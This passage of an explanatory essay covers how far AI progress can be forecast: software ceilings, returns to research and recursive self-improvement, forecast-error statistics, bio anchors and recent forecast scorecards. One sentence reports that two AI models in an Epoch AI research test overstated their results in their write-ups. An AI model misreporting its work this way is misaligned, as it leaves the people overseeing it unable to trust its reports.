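Chip makers could keep hiring because demand for better chips kept growing. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes, usually without saying so, that somebody will keep paying for a growing research effort.

### Ceilings in ordinary software

More research can't improve a technology that has reached its limit. This is unusually easy to see in software, because we can compare a program's speed with the maximum speed its computer allows.

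In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues sped up a common task, multiplying two square tables of numbers with about 4,000 rows and columns each. Their first program, in the convenient but slow language Python, took about six hours, and their last took less than half a second. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, puts the total speed-up at 62,806-fold, of which a factor of 47 came from rewriting the program in C, a faster language.

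A course at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, repeats the exercise with slightly different timings:

| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Share of the machine's maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Automatic optimization switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
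| Work spread over many cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work split into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Several multiplications per instruction | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| The same, with instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Loop order matters because a processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together, and the original order used only one of them before moving on. Small blocks also help because they fit into the fast memory next to the processor.

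All nine programs do the same 137 billion or so additions and multiplications, so every gain came from removing waste. The Python version wasted so much that an improvement of about 130,000-fold was possible, or 17 doublings in speed, and the programmers achieved almost 16 of them. The last version could be at most 2.4 times faster, and Intel's own library for this task is no faster than that version.

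The total is also large partly because the starting point was slow. The gain from the first C program to the last version is only about 3,000-fold, and Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that most applications won't see anything like 60,000. Still, a lot of everyday software is wasteful, partly because programmers reuse code written for a different purpose. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives an example in which each layer of borrowed code is 80 percent as efficient as a custom solution, so twenty layers make a program almost 90 times slower. Removing them can bring a large speed-up at first, followed by smaller gains that take far more effort.

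Once a program reaches the machine's maximum speed, making it faster requires a better algorithm, one that does the job in fewer steps. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. For example, a simple way to sort *n* items takes about *n*² steps, and a good way takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The good way is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

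The benefit of better algorithms therefore depends heavily on the size of the problem, as the transformer's advantage depends on training compute:

| Size of the problem (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In most of these fast-improving families, the first algorithm took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and a later one did not. For example, the obvious way to construct an optimal binary search tree (an arrangement of data for quick look-up) takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about *n*² steps for *n* items,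 and the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about *n* log *n* for trees that keep all their data at the ends of the branches. Sherry and Thompson found no better exact method published in the following half century.

Some algorithm families stopped improving because they had reached a mathematical limit. For instance, no method that sorts by comparing pairs of items can use fundamentally fewer than *n* log *n* comparisons. Other families may have received little attention, or may address problems that are still too hard. Progress on textbook algorithms has slowed. Researchers improved 34 percent of the families already known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades.

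Algorithms also improve much less predictably than chips. An algorithm family whose best member took about *n*² steps had a 0.5 percent chance per year of gaining one that takes about *n*. That improvement is a millionfold gain on a problem of size one million, but there may be no others for decades before or after it, so an average yearly rate describes the progress poorly.

The survey compares algorithms by the number of steps they take in theory, so a method that it counts as an improvement can be slower on a real computer. The best algorithms in theory for multiplying tables of numbers have so much overhead that Sherry and Thompson know of nobody who has used them. They checked for this problem in 65 percent of the families and found it was rare. They also included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes neural networks and is a bigger limitation for anyone interested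 in AI.

### When the output of research does research

Economists measure a field's response to effort by its returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times its output doubles when its cumulative research effort doubles. If effort has grown exponentially for a long time, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so *r* is 1/*β* in the model above. The table gives *r* for several of the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied.

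| Field | Period | Returns to research (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 5 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 0.14–0.22 |

Research productivity fell unusually quickly in chips because companies increased their effort so much, even though each doubling of effort produced far more improvement than it did in farming. Research in a young field may also get easier for a while. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before they began to fall.

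Chips did not improve faster and faster despite an *r* of 5, because denser chips did not produce more chip engineers. AI could be different, because if a better method makes AI models twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips to look for the next improvement.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much cumulative effort as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. With an *r* of 2 that ratio is 0.71, and with an *r* of 0.5 it is 2. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

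| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| Total | 34 months | 5 years | 31 years |

So progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. This is impossible, so at least one assumption of the model must fail before then. The assumptions are strong ones:

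- AI does all the research, and human researchers make no difference.
- Doubling efficiency doubles research effort. In reality, better training methods may produce a more capable model and not a larger number of equally capable ones, and it is hard to say how much research a more capable model is worth.
- Researchers never run short of anything else, such as chips for experiments or new data.
- *r* stays constant, so there is no ceiling nearby.

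AI could also shorten the engineering phase without a self-sustaining acceleration (one that continues with no growth in staff or chips). If AI raised research effort tenfold, and effort then grew at the same rate as it would have without AI, efficiency would eventually be 10^*r* times what it would have been, or about three times with an *r* of 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for such a jump across all of science. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. Once the two are of similar size, the combined total would grow at close to AI's pace. The argument is strongest in fields such as mathematics, where researchers mostly need to think, and weaker where they must wait for slow or expensive experiments.

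### Estimates for AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put *r* for AI at about 1, which is the dividing line. When methods improve at a steady pace, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For effort, they rely on estimates that the leading companies' staff grows 2–3× a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3×.

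Both growth rates are very uncertain. If better methods yield only 1.5× a year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small models, *r* is 0.4. If Ho's guess of 10× a year is right, *r* is 2.1. Research effort may also have grown much faster recently, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

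Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. They replace it with two links that outsiders can at least try to measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to track what models can do. The first link is how many points a gain in efficiency adds to the index, which they estimate from past models at about 4.5 per doubling. The second is how much each point adds to research effort. If *r* is 1, acceleration sustains itself only if each point adds at least 15 percent.

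They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of the 15 percent threshold. The staff would have had to become around ten times as productive to reach it.

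The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate and because it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If the true gain were twofold, a point would be worth about 4 percent. But the threshold also depends on *r*. With Ho's 10× a year, it falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent would be enough. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet feeding itself depends mainly on the productivity gain and *r*, and nobody has measured either well.

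The 9 percent is also averaged over more than a year, during which models became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 made better choices than human researchers half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. They expect the value of each extra point to keep rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

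### Why chips could set the pace

A company's supply of chips can limit its AI researchers in several ways, most obviously because they need chips to run experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of the models it released. If experiments are essential, a company that multiplies its AI researchers without buying more chips will mostly make them wait longer to run experiments. The severity of this limit depends mainly on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and the one study that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

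AI may also improve some parts of the work but not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI finds better methods for only one of them. Even if it reduced the cost of that process to zero, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress looks like the start of an explosion and then stalls. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making code run faster. Improvements of that kind also have the lowest limit, as the matrix multiplication example showed.

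Progress also depends on chips because some innovations help only at large scale. In the usual model of AI progress, capability is the efficiency of methods *A* times training compute *T*, so better methods can always substitute for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative, in which capability is *T* times whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 does nothing until the developer has more compute. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two models.

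Such methods may also be harder to discover with few chips. Forethought points out that a new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a small advantage is easy to miss. At a larger scale, the advantage grows and becomes obvious. If the transformer were invented today, even a terrible first version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If so, it would be hard to stop methods from improving while training runs keep growing, and limiting the size of training runs would also slow the search for better methods.

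The general idea is older than language models. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, and that faster computers let people try more of them. The history of textbook algorithms doesn't fit this well, because progress slowed after the 1970s while computers kept getting faster. But hardware should matter much more for AI, because people can't find good training methods with pencil and paper, as they often can with exact algorithms.

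Scale dependence leaves open whether AI research could take off on a fixed supply of chips. The slower gains at constant compute are a reason to expect less progress, but Forethought notes that scale dependence also makes past progress a worse guide to the future. A future stock of chips could be far larger than today's, and the methods that become useful at that scale might be much better than any found so far. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they knew larger models were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

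The supply of chips also depends on economics and politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute remains essential, such delays slow research as well as the spread of finished products.

### Has AI shortened the engineering so far?

In small, well-defined experiments, AI agents have made quick gains and then got stuck. Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents sped up training cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, but its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its exact shape may not mean much.

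In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

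These tests show how well AI does research alone, but companies combine it with thousands of skilled people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is the best evidence about the combination. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

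A doubling of the pace is large compared with earlier forecasts. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Task performance is a different measure, but a doubling within about a year makes those probabilities look low. The doubling does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because the leading companies were also adding chips and staff.

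By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains.

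The two statements may be compatible. The interview came later and may describe newer models, or AI's help may be part of what kept the index rising steadily. Chip makers needed 18 times the research effort to keep density doubling every two years. If AI research is getting harder too, a company could rely heavily on AI to do research and still see the index rise no faster. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how fast DeepMind's total research effort had grown, including the work that AI does.

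The results from Anthropic and Epoch AI also conflict less than they seem to, because an AI system that can't invent a good training method can still write and debug the code for a hundred experiments. Such work takes up much of the time between a discovery and a good product. On this evidence, AI is likely to shorten the engineering that follows a discovery before it shortens the wait for the next discovery.

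## How far ahead can such trends be extrapolated?

Forecasters can extend a past trend without knowing what will drive future improvements, and they can test this method on historical data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did so for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Their results show how quickly forecast errors grow for a quantity that people have measured for years. Forecasting when AI will gain a new ability is harder because it also requires a guess about how much progress that ability needs.

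### How the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Every shock shifts the whole future path, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms instead assumes that the cost will return to the line after an unusual year.

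Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *m* the number of years of past data and *τ* the number of years ahead. The forecast error has two parts:

- The shocks of the next *τ* years add up. Their combined variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *K*²*τ*.
- The forecaster has to estimate the drift from *m* past changes, and this estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same mistake *τ* times, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

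The total variance is *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Suppose a cost has halved every two years for 20 years, *K* is 0.2, and we want to forecast ten years ahead. The error in the logarithm of the cost has a variance of 0.2² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.6. The square root is 0.77, so the forecast cost could easily be wrong by a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. The central forecast is a 32-fold fall, and the actual fall should be between 15-fold and 70-fold about two times in three. The logarithm falls by 0.35 a year, so the same error means reaching a target cost about 2.2 years early or late.

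Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible past year, using only the six latest yearly costs available at the time. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

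They therefore let a fraction *θ* of each shock carry over into the next year. The variance becomes

*K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)].

With *θ* = 0.63, the error in the example grows from a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, or three years in the date. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they had observed, so the correction is partly fitted to those errors. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gives 0.25, for an error factor of 2.5, but that value failed their tests.

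The example's value of *K* is also slightly low. Technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks, and the trend across the 53 technologies suggests a *K* of about 0.28 for a cost that halves every two years. That raises the error to a factor of 4.4, or a little over four years of progress. The table applies the corrected formula to some of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, using their estimates of drift and *K*.

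| Technology | Halving time of cost | *K* | Years of data (*m*) | Typical error in cost after 10 years | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.4 years | 0.24 | 37 | 3.2× | 2.3 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 1.5 years | 0.38 | 36 | 6.2× | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.8 years | 0.83 | 12 | About 110× | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 6.9 years | 0.15 | 33 | 2.1× | 7 years |

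DRAM became cheaper almost as fast as transistors, but much less steadily, so its forecasts are far less certain. Forecasts for solar panels have the smallest error in cost but the largest in date, because a price that falls slowly takes years to make up even a small difference. A forecast can also be uncertain enough that the price might not fall at all. Starting from 2013 prices, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

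### How much past data is enough?

Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast has an error variance of 15*K*² before the correction for correlated shocks. With two and a half years of data, about the length of the faster AI trend that began in 2024, the variance would be 50*K*².

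Measuring more often would not improve the estimate of drift much. Drift, the average rate of change, is estimated as the total change divided by the elapsed time, so the estimate depends only on the first and last measurements. A chart that gains dozens of new AI models a year therefore looks better supported than it is, because the extra points don't lengthen the record.

Old data are useful only if the trend has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecasts kept improving as they used more years of data, up to 16, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This suggests that most trends were fairly stable. Some did break, as computer speed did when Dennard scaling ended, and the measured errors include the effects of any breaks in the data. But because those errors are averaged over 53 technologies, they are little help in estimating the chance that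 a particular trend will break.

Survivorship bias probably makes the forecast errors look too small. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Many of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals from a 1972 book, and few of the records are long enough to test a 20-year forecast. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

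Expert judgement is not obviously better than mechanical forecasting, whose errors we can at least measure. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Time or production?

Forecasters can also extend a cost trend using Wright's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. If production causes the improvement, forecasters should extrapolate from the number of units made rather than the date.

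Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with Moore's law, here meaning a steady yearly fall in cost, for 51 technologies. The Wright's law forecasts had an advantage because they used each industry's actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Even so, their errors were only slightly smaller, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

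Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which relates cost to time, are hard to separate using transistor data. The transistor's cost fell by about 44 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which doubled every 1.2 years. Together these rates imply that the cost halved every 1.4 years, the same result Moore's law gives directly. The two laws make identical forecasts if cumulative production grows exponentially.

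Uneven production could separate the effects of time and cumulative production, but a boom or slump in one year barely changes the running total. Accounting for production reduces the unexplained yearly variation in transistor costs only from 0.240 to 0.226. Ho and colleagues had much the same difficulty with language models, because newer models are usually also larger.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when production growth is about to change. If transistor production had grown half as fast, Wright's law would have predicted that cost would halve every 2.8 years, while Moore's law would have predicted no change in the rate at which cost fell. A government deciding whether to subsidize a technology needs to know which law is right. It can't easily find out from past costs, because cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may have caused the growth in production.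 Lafond and colleagues also cite cases in which a technology improved a great deal before anyone had produced much of it.

### The missing threshold

Both laws predict the cost of something that already exists. To predict a new capability from a trend, a forecaster must also know the point on the trend at which the capability will appear, and nobody can measure that in advance.

If the estimated threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast is off by 3.3 doublings, which is 6.6 years if the quantity doubles every two years and 2.2 years if it doubles every eight months. An error in the threshold therefore matters less when the trend is fast. But biological estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI can differ by many factors of ten.

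An early example is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, uses this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as his first example of a method that he says has never worked. He wrote much of the article as imaginary conversations, in which an imaginary Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010.

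Several readers objected that the real Moravec had not said this. In one section heading he predicted human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, and he treated fast enough hardware as necessary for AI but not sufficient. His hardware forecast was good, since one commenter estimates that hardware crossed his threshold in 2008. Whether the whole forecast was good depends on whether we judge it against 2010 or 2028.

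Anyone who expected human-level AI in 2010 had confused the computing power needed to run a mind with the total computation needed to train one. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 300 years at ten trillion operations a second.

### The biological anchors report

The best-known attempt to estimate the training threshold is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains her method, which has roughly four steps:

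1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network of similar power would need with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that figure each year as methods improve.
4. Forecast how much compute the largest project could buy, from the price of computing and the willingness to spend, and find the year in which it is enough.

The comparisons with biology, or anchors, gave very different thresholds. One used the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and another used all the computation in animals' brains during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted distribution, which gave about even odds that 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times what GPT-3 had used, would be enough with 2020 methods.

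According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023), the model's probability of having enough compute is 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra's own median date was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. She warned when she first shared the work, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that many of her numbers were still changing.

Cotra greatly underestimated how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given task. She expected it to halve every two to three and a half years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3× a year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve fastest on a narrow task with a clear score. She said she had spent less time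 on this assumption than on any other main input.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compares Ajeya Cotra's assumption about training efficiency with a later estimate of 3× improvement a year, which is at the top of the range that most studies find. He argues that AlexNet was the wrong test because by 2019 its performance was easy to match and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do so with less compute, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

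Chess supports this explanation, because better methods bring larger gains at higher levels of performance, as they did for the transformer. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes tests of old and new chess programs on different hardware. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. The gain from modern hardware is far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware seems to matter most for reaching the 1995 level. Better software matters much more for matching the programs of 2015, since the old programs could hardly play that well on any computer.

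### Was one number to blame?

Alexander concludes that this single input ruined an otherwise impressive forecast. He cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put newer figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model. The expected date of human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. But Crox also changed the figure for growth in training compute, so the recalculation does not isolate the effect of better methods.

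A simpler calculation can separate the two. Cotra's threshold was 10¹² times the compute used for GPT-3. After 2025 she expected spending to double, and the price of compute to halve, every 2.5 years, so that training compute would grow by about 1.7× a year. Crox used 3.6×. The table shows how long it takes to gain a factor of 10¹² if each rate stays constant from 2020. (This leaves out the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025.)

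| Yearly gain from better methods | Compute grows 1.7× a year | Compute grows 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 34 years | 18 years |
| 3× | 17 years | 12 years |

Correcting either rate alone roughly halves the wait, so the compute forecast mattered about as much as the methods forecast, at least over such a long period.

Cotra had good reason to expect compute to grow more slowly, because spending can't keep rising at its recent pace for long. If chips deliver 1.49× as much computing per dollar each year, 3.6× annual growth in compute requires spending to rise by about 2.4× a year. At that rate, a project that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost roughly $200 billion after 12 years and $40 trillion after 18. Moore foresaw the slowdown of 1975 by examining each source of growth separately, and AI forecasters need to do the same.

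The results also depend heavily on who supplies the inputs. Hadshar reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their 1.6-year halving time for better methods was closer than hers to what happened, but they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that when Hadshar published the comparison in 2023.

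The same superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070 when asked directly, although the model produced 35 percent from their inputs. They evidently did not accept the model's threshold.

### Was the threshold wrong?

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2021 was that the brain's use of resources is weak evidence of what an engineered mind would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year computers reach 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, and thought that people can rarely predict when an invention will arrive until it is about two years away.

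The AI researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on compute. He thought computing power was the best single guide to past progress because it had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. That is a good reason to include compute in a forecast, but we cannot use it to work out how much compute is enough.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that the threshold was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It compares her method to a rough estimate made by multiplying several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This works only when each guess is roughly right. Averaging anchors can't help if none of them is related to the quantity we want, and the article takes the nematodes as a sign that none was.

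Alexander anticipates this objection and argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an anchor based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. He also thinks the choice of task length matters little across twelve orders of magnitude. That seems too generous, because if the compute needed grows in proportion to task length, going from one second to one year multiplies it by about 30 million, or more than seven of the twelve orders of magnitude.

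It is too early to judge Cotra's threshold itself, because transformative AI, as she defines it, has not arrived. If effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) has grown by 10.7× a year since 2020, as Crox's figures imply, it is now around 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, her central threshold will have been too high by a factor of nearly 10,000. If it arrives in 2032, the threshold will have been about right, and the low growth rates she assumed will explain nearly all of the error in her forecast.

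Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but he gave no date that we can score in the same way. The two sides also disagree about why progress was faster. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* counts reasoning models as the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had expected. Its reason is that GPT-5 used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Astral Codex Ten considers reasoning models too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

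A more modest use of the report is less vulnerable to these objections. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, emphasizes on his blog Cold Takes that this century we will probably go from having too little compute for a brain-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates require. That claim sets rough limits on the date without pinpointing it.

Newer models use a different threshold but have the same problem. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs. This is an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to lose all its human software engineers instead. In an earlier update, the AI Futures Project reported that one forecaster's median date for the automated coder had moved more than a year earlier in the space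 of three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its measurements.

### Recent forecasts of AI

Forecasts over one or two years depend less on distant thresholds, and enough of them have now come due to compare with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months, including his own, and found that most had predicted too little progress.

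| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
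| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | By October 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks what they promised to deliver within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

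These misses are not independent evidence of a general bias towards caution. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and task length, all for the same reason. Correlated errors of this kind also forced Farmer and Lafond to widen their ranges.

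Forecasts over a shorter period were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were somewhat too low for a test of computer use (60 percent, against a result of 72.6 percent) and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. Todd's forecasts also improved after he accepted the faster trend.

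Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it has not had one. A forecaster could therefore be too cautious about AI's test scores and still be right about the economy.

Todd's worst forecast was about a threshold, whether AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He gave this a 7 percent chance, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, in the same month that it reached 94 percent on FrontierMath. Someone who had predicted that score exactly could still have failed to predict what a model with that score could do.

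## If a new kind of AI were discovered, how much engineering would remain?

Most forecasts of AI assume that language models will keep improving. Some researchers expect a different kind of AI to replace them, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, and they disagree about how much engineering would then remain before it surpassed people at almost everything. Steven Byrnes thinks a small team could do that engineering within about two years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano expect weaker, more expensive versions to change the world before the strong one arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think any new method would take decades to spread through the economy.

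### Thirty person-years or millions

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that getting from a new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He attributes a much larger estimate, millions of person-years, to AI 2027, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He expects the transition from first results to superintelligence to take two years at most, and he does not rule out that it could happen in a single training run.

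Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in our genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, without further modification. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and which someone will eventually find.

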